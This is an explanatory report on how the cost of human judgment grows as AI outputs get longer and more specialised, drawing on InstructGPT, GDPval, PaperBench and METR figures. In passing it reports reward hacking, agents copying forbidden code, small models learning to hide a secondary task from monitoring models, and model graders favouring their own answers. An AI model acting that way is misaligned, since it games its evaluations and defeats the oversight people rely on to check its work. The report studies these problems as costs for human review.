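# The rising cost of human judgment as AI tasks grow longer and need expertise

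## What a human judgment is used for and what makes it expensive

AI developers use people's evaluations of model outputs to train and test their models. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This alone does not make it follow instructions or answer truthfully, and nobody can write a formula that scores a short story or a legal memo. So developers pay people to say which outputs are better, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. A human judgment is one person's evaluation of one output, or of several side by side. A comparison is a judgment of which of two or more outputs is better.

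Judging a chat answer of a few paragraphs is quick work that most careful readers can do. Models now also write long reports, change large bodies of code and act as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools, sometimes over hours. A person who judges that kind of work has much more to read and check, and may have to be a lawyer or an engineer to notice what is wrong with it. The cost of one judgment depends mostly on the person's pay and on the evaluation time, which is the time needed to read, check and judge the output. How much that cost matters depends on how many judgments a developer has to buy, which depends on how training uses them.

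### How comparisons train a model

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often failed to do what the user asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 compared pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the whole set must have held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million.

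OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. If output A gets the score s(A) and output B gets s(B), the estimated chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores mean each option has an even chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices the contractors made.

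The last step used no new human judgments. InstructGPT wrote answers to a separate set of about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, then adjusted InstructGPT to earn higher scores. The procedure also subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point, because too much training against a reward model produces answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

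The reward model exists largely to save money. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had developed the method on simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Agents learning these tasks need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to score all of it would have been too expensive. Contractors instead compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

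It can only do that for behaviour that resembles what people have already judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. The agent had changed, and the old comparisons no longer covered what it did. A developer therefore usually has to collect new judgments as a model improves or moves on to new kinds of task.

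### Judgments for testing

People also judge outputs to find out how good a finished model is. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, and 85 percent of the time the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3. Judgments of this kind are not used to train the model, or to train a reward model that could score other outputs, so each new model needs a new round of judging.

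Testing a model takes far fewer human judgments than training one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three graders compared each output with a human professional's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. InstructGPT's training took about 33,000 rankings. A developer may be able to afford expert judgments for testing but not for training, so the fact that companies still pay experts to grade test outputs is weak evidence that they could afford to train that way.

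Training can tolerate noisier judgments than evaluation can. Any two InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons, yet OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, "for cost reasons" (Ouyang et al.). Individual errors partly cancel out over tens of thousands of rankings. They cancel out less in a test of 220 tasks, which is presumably why GDPval used three graders.

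### The price of one comparison

The cost of one comparison is

C = k × m × w × (r/j + t)

Here k is the number of people who judge the same item, m is the data vendor's markup on the wage, and w is the hourly wage. A rater takes r hours to read the material that the outputs respond to, and j comparisons share one such reading. Once the rater knows the material, each comparison takes t hours to judge. A project that needs N comparisons costs N × C.

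The division by j reflects a real saving in time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had people compare summaries of short passages from novels. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took about 1.5, so a single comparison would have taken 4 minutes. With three comparisons per passage, the estimate drops to 2.5/3 + 1.5, or 2.3 minutes per comparison, and in practice Wu and colleagues measured 1.8 minutes.

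Someone who ranks summary A above B and B above C has already settled A against C, so three overlapping comparisons carry less information than three separate ones. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they treated the pairs from one ranking as independent examples. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning it fit its training data too closely to do well on new cases.

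A bigger limit applies to long work, because r covers only the material that the comparisons share, while reading and checking the outputs counts toward t. When a model turns a one-line request into a 40-page report, r is close to zero and t makes up nearly all of the total, so a larger j hardly helps. Ranking several reports together still saves a little, since the rater has to read every report but only once.

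In a hypothetical chat comparison, one rater earning $20 an hour spends 2 minutes in all, and the vendor charges 1.5 times the rater's pay. The comparison costs 1.5 × $20 × 2/60, or $1. GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a professional deliverable. At $90 an hour and the same markup, one such judgment would cost about $245. That hourly rate is well inside the $24 to $300 that AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found on offer in law, medicine and finance in December 2026.

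Time accounts for most of the gap, since it rose by a factor of 54.5 while the wage rose by a factor of 4.5. The assumptions about pay still matter. Patwardhan and colleagues priced the same 109 minutes at $86, using median national wages and no markup.

Across 33,000 judgments, the number of rankings in InstructGPT's training set, $1 apiece comes to $33,000 and $245 apiece to about $8 million. Three raters per item would make it $24 million. (InstructGPT's real bill was surely different, since ranking up to nine outputs takes longer than comparing two.)

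### Where the argument comes from

Researchers worried about this before language models were of much use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems, one of which was an objective "too expensive to evaluate frequently". They called it "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body, and the second became the usual name. In their example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That inspection takes too long to repeat for every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may do well by covering the dirt up. Amodei and colleagues asked how to make the best use of a limited amount of oversight, for instance by combining a few thorough evaluations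 with many quick, approximate ones.

Two years later, the examples had moved from offices to intellectual work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imagined training an agent to write fantasy novels, where the user has to read an entire novel to give one reward. They asked whether developers could make a reward model accurate enough with the data they could label "within a realistic budget", and proposed that other models help the user by, for example, summarising the plot or checking the grammar. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, addressed a different difficulty, that a task may be too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. They proposed building the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems.

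Later work tends to treat the two difficulties together. Wu and colleagues set out to study tasks that take a lot of time to evaluate or that require specialised knowledge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also includes both agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. The distinction matters because money can pay for more hours of review, and often for an expert, but it does not help when no available expert can judge the output. An argument about cost has little bearing on that case.

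### Four premises and a conclusion

As an argument about cost, the worry goes like this:

1. Evaluation time grows with the output.
2. Wages grow with the expertise that the judgment needs.
3. The number of judgments needed does not fall enough to make up for this.
4. No cheaper substitute is as good.

Therefore human feedback becomes the binding constraint on training, that is, the input whose increase would improve the result most per dollar spent.

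In the video-game experiments of 2017, raters needed a moment to grasp even a very short clip, and beyond that their time rose roughly in line with the clip's length. Some outputs, however, are quick to check no matter how long they took to make. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take exponentially long to find but is easy to check. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

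Even if that assumption is right, evaluation time could still grow. The checking ratio is evaluation time divided by the time a skilled person would need to do the task. At a ratio of one quarter, evaluation takes 15 minutes for a one-hour task and 10 hours for a 40-hour task. For evaluation time not to grow, the ratio would have to fall about as fast as the tasks get longer.

The claim about wages would be false if people without credentials could judge expert work just as well, perhaps with help, or if experts became plentiful and cheap. InstructGPT's contractors generally skipped prompts that called for expertise they lacked. That is fine when those prompts are not the focus of the work, but now they often are. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

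In the worked example, the price of a judgment rose 245-fold, so the total cost stays flat only if the number of judgments falls from 33,000 to about 135. Such a drop is conceivable. Leike and colleagues suggested that a model that has already picked up concepts such as fairness or cooperation might need far less feedback than one that learns them from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and about code, although both made up a tiny part of its training data. The Pong agent is evidence against this, as its developers needed new comparisons because the behaviour was new.

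The claim about substitutes fails if a model that grades outputs, a program that checks results, or a written list of criteria does the job as well as a person. That standard is probably too strict, because a substitute that is slightly worse and a hundred times cheaper may be the better buy. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human graders 66 percent of the time, and human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the grader as a full replacement. For training, the kind of error matters more than the gap in agreement, because random disagreement averages out, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, as the robot does when it covers up the dirt.

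Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. When judgments become more expensive, each dollar spent on them buys less improvement, which makes them less of a binding constraint by the definition above. The argument also needs to show that the other inputs lose their value when judgments run short. Leike and colleagues offer some support for this by reproducing an Atari result in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher scores from that model while its true game score collapsed. More computing power would not have helped there. Whether the training of current models works the same way is an empirical question.

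An input can be the main limit on progress even when it is cheap. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing, and concluded that further reductions in human time were already bringing diminishing returns. InstructGPT's two fine-tuning stages used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. Collecting the data also cost little compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues judged that spending more on this kind of training would be more cost-effective than training a larger model. If they were right, human feedback may well have been the main limit in 2022, even though it cost very little.

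## How long it takes to judge long documents and professional work

Published evaluations usually report how often raters agreed, but seldom how long they took. For short outputs, a reasonable figure is four minutes, the time Wu and colleagues' contractors needed to compare two summaries. The best figures for long outputs come from GDPval, because OpenAI timed the professionals who did the grading.

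### What GDPval timed

GDPval covers nine sectors that each make up more than 5 percent of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14). These experts wrote requests like those they get at work, attached the accompanying files, and supplied a finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. Each of the 1,320 tasks then went through about five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the timings cover those 220.

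A grader from the same occupation read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and wrote a justification. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task, which comes to $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Grading took 109 minutes, or $86. The experts estimated their own task times, and other experts in the occupation checked those estimates. The grading time was recorded by the grading software and counts only the first time a grader saw a given task.

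That gives a checking ratio of 109/404, or 27 percent. The ratio of dollar costs is slightly lower, at 24 percent. The dollar figures imply an average wage of about $54 an hour for doing the tasks and $47 an hour for grading them. Since both use the same wage for each occupation, the difference means that checking took a smaller share of the task time in better-paid occupations. This slightly helps anyone who has to pay lawyers and engineers to judge outputs.

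### When checking costs more than the model saves

Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, checks the result, and does the whole job over again if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For w they use the model's win rate against the human deliverable. The model saves time if T is less than H, which simplifies to

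w > (M + R)/H

The model's time per task, M, has little effect on the threshold. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, so it took about 4.5 minutes per task, and the threshold is (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28 percent. Without M, the threshold equals the checking ratio, 109/404, or 27 percent.

Putting the average times into the formula reproduces all four published one-try figures below. A figure under 1 means the expert would have been faster alone.

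| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is well below the threshold, and an expert who tries it first works about 15 percent longer than one who doesn't use it. o4-mini is just above the threshold and saves almost no time. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one passes. The expected time is then (M + R)/w, which has the same break-even point. The gains and losses are larger because each failed attempt adds another 109 minutes of review.

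Checking also limits the speed-up to 404/109, or 3.7 times, because even a model that finished instantly and always won would leave 109 minutes of review. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly criticizes the popular claim that models do such work a hundred times faster and cheaper than people, because it counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into everything else.

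As models improve, more of the remaining time goes into checking. With GPT-5, review accounts for 109 of an expected 360 minutes. Aman Arora's December 2025 guide to Patwardhan and colleagues' benchmark gives a newer win rate of 70.9 percent, apparently for GPT-5.2. At that rate and the same review time, the expected total falls to about 231 minutes, and review takes up nearly half of it. (The newer figure may count ties as wins, which would make the comparison with GPT-5's 39 percent too flattering.)

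### How firm the 27 percent is

The win rate is a doubtful measure of whether work is good enough, because a deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only the deliverables rated that badly, about 82 percent of GPT-5's work overall would pass, and the speed-up from trying the model once would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Patwardhan and colleagues also make the model look worse than it is by leaving out the review that a human colleague's work normally gets, and better than it is by leaving out the harm a catastrophic mistake can do.

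Median wages probably understate what people with 14 years of experience earn. This makes both dollar figures too low but should have little effect on the ratio between them.

The 109 minutes include reading the request and its files, so a grader who returns to the same task is probably faster. Graders also had a professional's version to compare with the model's, while a manager who gets a single draft has less to read but no second version for comparison.

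The 404-minute completion time is the most uncertain figure. The same paper also gives an average of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would lower the checking ratio to 19 percent. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded times from experts who did these tasks without AI, and these are much shorter, averaging between 1.3 and 3.7 hours in 11 of 13 occupation groups. Those averages cover only the tasks on which the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the expert. Such tasks are probably the shorter ones, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours. Still, if three hours were typical of the whole set, the checking ratio would be about 60 percent, and none of the four models in the table would save any time.

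So the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between a fifth and well over a half.

### The bill for grading one model

The break-even point matters to someone who wants the work done, but a developer who buys judgments to test or train a model pays for the review whether the output is good or bad.

The 1,980 comparisons needed for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000 at 109 minutes and $86 each. This is probably too high, because 109 minutes is the time for a first look. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the average comparison took over an hour. If each took exactly an hour, the total would be 1,980 hours and about $94,000. Grading the seven models they tested therefore cost somewhere between $660,000 and $1.2 million, at median wages and with no vendor's markup. With the $90 hourly wage and 50 percent markup of the earlier example, one model would cost about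 $485,000 at 109 minutes per comparison.

A large developer can afford these sums to grade a few flagship models, but they are much harder to justify for every intermediate version. Most academic groups cannot afford them. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the benchmark's limitations and give it as their reason for releasing an automated grader.

### Who grades it now

The automated grader is a version of GPT-5 that compares two deliverables the way the experts did. Its agreement with the experts is 66 percent, compared with 71 percent between experts. A judgment scores 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two scores. Because a grader that called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50 percent, the gap between 66 and 71 percent is more significant than it looks. The automated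 grader is 16 points above 50 percent, about three-quarters of the 21 points for a second expert.

Some of the grader's errors are also systematic. It agreed less with people when it graded OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. This is a problem because OpenAI uses the test on its own models. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they need internet access or software that it lacks.

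Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. As models get closer to professional quality, two experts are more likely to disagree, so a developer needs more judgments to reach the same confidence. This raises the total cost even if each evaluation takes the same time.

In 2026, several research groups ran GDPval without human graders for their main results. Zeinali and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models, compare outputs with the experts' deliverables. Their results by occupation add up to 128 wins or ties in 220 tasks for GLM 5.2, or 58 percent. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons used to check it, or 72 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 55 and 85 percent.

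*RRSI* (2026) used three models from different developers as judges and took the majority vote. Each model judged every pair of deliverables in both orders, because a model may prefer whichever comes first.

Others no longer compare outputs with a professional's deliverable. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a variant that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists among its additional evaluations. A model judge compares two systems' outputs, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings rank the systems against each other but don't measure whether their work would satisfy a professional, so they can't be used in the break-even formula.

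OpenAI still uses GDPval. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) linked larger gains on the benchmark to faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models.

Model judges do better on narrower questions. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tests agents that build financial models in spreadsheets and uses a model judge to score separate aspects of each workbook. On 460 cases, the judge matched the consensus of three experts 86.7 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 89.4 percent of the time. The true gap is probably wider, because a consensus of three experts is less noisy than any one expert and therefore easier to match.

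### Reports and books

No timings for written reports are as good as GDPval's, but we can work some out from what raters earned. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collects six sets of long outputs with human judgments. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word), compared with a median of 142 in MT-Bench, a widely used earlier test of AI judges.

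One of the six sets consists of AI-written clinical literature reviews of about 4,800 tokens each. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology each compared 90 pairs, judging only the depth of analysis. They earned about 58,000 yuan in total at about 100 yuan an hour, which implies about 580 hours of work. That averages 48 minutes for each of the 720 judgments, or less if some of the money went to other work. Reading both reviews in a pair would take half an hour at 240 words a minute.

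Chen and colleagues built another set themselves, with 640 research reports in Chinese and English and a median length of about 9,600 tokens. Two annotators scored each report on its logical structure, presentation and bias, without checking every fact. The work cost about $2,260, or at most $1.77 per judgment. At the clinical raters' pay of about $14 an hour, that covers less than eight minutes. To spend even 20 minutes on each report, the annotators would have had to work for about $5 an hour, so it seems few of the reports got a close reading.

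Chen and colleagues had two researchers rank four scientific surveys on each of 41 computer science topics. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens and take around six hours to read in full. Reading all of them for every topic would have taken the two researchers almost 500 hours combined, though Chen and colleagues give no timings for this task and the researchers may well have skimmed. Books take even longer, and Wu and colleagues' raters needed about 12 hours just to read one.

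A developer can avoid most of this reading by having a model check each report against a long list of narrow criteria. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRBench Pro*, using 144 research questions and 44,102 criteria that a model wrote from Wikipedia, or about 300 per report. A person who spent one minute on each criterion would need 735 hours to grade one AI system, and Huang and colleagues graded 16. The model's verdicts were close to human labels, with an F1 score of 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). But the criteria only test whether a report covers certain facts, which is easier to judge than the quality of its analysis.

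### Does evaluation time grow in proportion to length?

| What the rater judges | Rater | Minutes per judgment | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries of a passage from a novel | Contractor | 4 | Wu and colleagues' measured averages |
| One research report of about 9,600 tokens | Annotator with a relevant background | Under 8 | Total pay in Chen and colleagues, assuming $14 an hour |
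| Two clinical reviews of about 4,800 tokens each | Graduate student in medicine or biology | Up to 48 | Total pay and hourly rate in Chen and colleagues |
| Two or more professional deliverables | Experienced professional | 109 | Grading software, first look only, in Patwardhan and colleagues |

Larger pieces of work clearly take longer to evaluate, but length alone is a poor predictor of the time needed. The research reports were twice as long as the clinical reviews, yet each seems to have received about a third as much evaluation time. This is probably mainly because evaluators were asked to judge different things. Someone can score a report's layout and organisation by skimming it, but has to follow the argument to judge the depth of a clinical analysis. None of these datasets varies length while keeping everything else the same, so the exact relationship is unknown.

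The time needed to judge a document may grow faster or slower than its length. Reading time is proportional to length if the rater reads everything. The time needed to check that sections agree with each other can grow faster, because going from 10 sections to 20 raises the number of pairs to compare from 45 to 190. But a rater who finds a fatal error can stop there, however much of the document is left.

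Graders in GDPval must often have stopped early. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but did not provide it. A grader notices a missing file in seconds. As models stop making such mistakes, the remaining flaws will take expertise and close reading to find, so evaluation time may rise even if outputs don't get longer.

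Spending longer on a judgment does not seem to make it more reliable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 73 percent of their comparisons of short answers. GDPval's professionals agreed 71 percent of the time, and three experts who scored 200 long research reports in one of Chen and colleagues' datasets agreed 68 percent of the time. The three studies measure agreement differently, so the small decline means little. But if a two-hour judgment is about as noisy as one that takes a few minutes, a developer cannot expect to need fewer judgments just because each one takes longer.

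## How long it takes to judge code changes and agent runs

A rater can judge most reports by reading them and checking their facts. With code, the rater also has to check that it works when it runs, often alongside other code they have never seen. The length of a code change therefore predicts evaluation time even less well than the length of a document does.

### What a code reviewer does

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, which lists the lines added and removed. A second programmer reviews it before it goes into the main version. The reviewer has to understand what the change is for, read it, predict how it will affect the rest of the program, and often run it to check that prediction.

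Reading time is roughly proportional to the number of changed lines, but the number of possible effects can grow much faster. Three new on/off settings give 8 combinations that have to work, and ten give 1,024. A large change is also more likely to alter something that other parts of the program depend on, and the reviewer then has to look at those unedited parts too.

The size of a code change still matters less than its difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group, uses language models to estimate how long code would take to write by hand, and it tells them that line count is a weak signal. A mechanical rename across 500 lines is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. These are times for writing code, but code that is hard to get right is usually hard to check too.

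Reviewers need to know some things that aren't written down anywhere. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) quotes a programmer whose project had to keep a line because of an odd case of backward compatibility, which the AI couldn't have known about. A reviewer who was also unaware of it could easily approve a change that deleted the line.

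In the cost formula, learning a codebase is part of r, the reading that several judgments share. The projects that Becker and colleagues studied averaged 1.1 million lines, so this can be a lot of reading. An expert who stays with one project can spread it over many judgments, but an AI company that wants judgments from hundreds of projects needs it done separately for each one.

### What METR's 2025 trial measured

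Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed it had cut the time by 20 percent.

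The researchers also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In usable recordings of 44 tasks with AI available, the programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of the trial's average two-hour task. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line the AI wrote. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, so they spent some of their reviewing time on code they threw away.

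The 9 percent figure and GDPval's 27 percent checking ratio measure different things. The programmers wrote part of the code themselves. Testing and debugging had a separate label, so the 9 percent leaves out much of the checking that involves running code. It also includes some repair work that isn't evaluation.

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, so the 9 percent of that time spent on review equals about 11 percent of the time a task would have taken without AI. If the AI did 40 percent of the work on an average task, reviewing that work took about 27 percent as long as doing it by hand would have. If it did only 20 percent, review took more than half as long. The trial is therefore compatible with GDPval's figure, but also with much higher and lower ones.

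The completion times also exclude the time a second programmer spent reviewing most of the pull requests. Programmers spent about as long on revisions after that review whether or not they had used AI, which suggests that reviewers didn't find the AI-assisted changes much worse. Reviewers may have had more to read, though, because programmers using AI wrote 47 percent more code for each hour they had expected the task to take without it. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

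Repeating the trial with newer models has been difficult. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer AI does speed programmers up, but some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also run several agents at once, so a task's start-to-finish time no longer shows how much work it took.

METR (2026) analysed transcripts of its own staff's sessions with coding agents. It counted a ten-minute window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Someone who reads a long code change for half an hour without typing adds almost nothing to that total. The method may be good enough for estimating productivity, but it undercounts the time people spend reviewing.

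### When agents write most of the code

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and METR's *Notes* use this figure to estimate how much coding agents speed up researchers. Suppose a programmer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. If review time grows in proportion to the code, reviewing with the same care would now take eight hours, a full working day. Then either unreviewed changes pile up, or people review them less thoroughly, or something other than a person does the reviewing.

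OpenAI describes a team that chose the last option. Its coding agent, Codex, reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises until they all approve. Human review of pull requests is optional, and over time the team has handed almost all reviewing to agents. Changes therefore don't have to wait for a person, but human judgment is still useful. METR found that project maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the agent-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests.

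The volume of agent output is also growing outside engineering. OpenAI reports that Codex produces 99.8 percent of the output tokens generated inside the company in a week, and that employees without technical jobs regularly use it for coding and data work. Some of these employees presumably couldn't review the code even if they had the time.

### Grading what an agent leaves behind

Raters can judge both the finished product of an agent run and the log of actions that led to it. They can often grade the product without reading the log, but even that can take days.

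Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* at OpenAI to test whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The agent must write all the code and a script that runs the experiments. An author of each paper helped write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for grading the result. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, an average of about 416 per paper, ranging from 69 to 1,963.

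Starace and colleagues split the requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. If each check took the full 15 minutes, an average attempt would take 104 hours to grade. For their cost comparison, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt, which seems low because grading took experts tens of hours in their early experiments.

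Even so, grading costs more than the work being graded. A 12-hour run by an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, a third of the cost of having an expert grade it. Grading three attempts at each of the 20 papers would take 720 hours and cost $72,000. Grading all 646 runs in the study would cost about $775,000. Starace and colleagues instead used an AI judge, which cost about $66 per attempt and matched human grades with an F1 score of 0.83.

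Some machine learning PhDs and doctoral students also attempted the task, and their best attempts on three papers earned 41 percent of the available points after 48 hours of work. With 12 hours of grading for 48 hours of work, the checking ratio is 25 percent, close to GDPval's. The ratio might be lower for a complete replication, which would take much longer than 48 hours, but it would double if grading took 24 hours instead of 12.

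Starace and colleagues run each submission on a fresh machine as well as reading its code, because they consider it infeasible to establish fully that code is correct without running it. Running the code also helps them distinguish results it computed from results the agent typed in. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, so the extra step added little time here.

A cheaper version of the test grades only the code, without running it. One o1 agent scored 43 percent on this version, compared with 24 percent on the full test, and its scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48). The cheaper version requires less of the agent, which explains some of the gap, but a rater who only reads code would probably still pass a lot of code that doesn't produce the right results.

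### Reading the log

Some faults don't show in an agent's finished work. PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code, but a copied file can look just like one the agent wrote. The evidence of copying is in the log, which records the web pages the agent opened and the commands it ran.

Reading a whole log is rarely practical. PaperBench's main runs could last up to 12 hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a $2,600 run on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, in which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens in an hour, or about 135,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need more than nine hours to read that.

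On this assumption, a 12-hour run would take about 112 hours to read, and a 19-day run about two working years. These figures are too high because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, but the log also contains the programs' output, which adds to the reading. A log can therefore take many times as long to read as the product takes to grade, so reviewers need a way to find the parts that matter.

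The simplest tool is a text search. Starace and colleagues searched their logs for the addresses of forbidden websites, and a person checked each match by reading a few lines around it. They disqualified 10 of the 646 runs. Spending even one hour on each log would have taken 646 hours. But the search only catches addresses on the list, so it would have missed an agent that found the same code somewhere else.

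METR collects about 1,000 runs for each model it tests, six per task. At an hour per run, one person would need about six months to read all the logs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the task was meant to measure. Several people then check the flagged runs. The whole evaluation, including setup and repairs, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

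These savings depend on the unflagged runs being free of problems. METR's *Notes* also describe research in which small models learned to hide a secondary task from larger models monitoring them. Reading only the flagged logs would miss such cases, so it makes sense for people to read a random sample of the unflagged ones too.

Working from summaries also saves time. In its study of staff transcripts, METR gave a language model a summary of each session and asked how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed almost 900 hours to judge all 5,305 transcripts. According to Epoch AI, METR found that such estimates were within a factor of two to three of human ones. That is accurate enough for studying a trend, but a summary can easily leave out the one command that shows an agent cheated.

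### How fast the tasks are growing

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. This length is in human working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

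*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Cotra (2026), gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks are long enough to test such models and METR often has to guess how long those tasks take people.

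METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also reports that measurement is getting harder.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

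The tasks AI can handle in real work may also be much shorter than those it can handle in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work does lag behind the tests, raters will face very long tasks later than METR's trend suggests.

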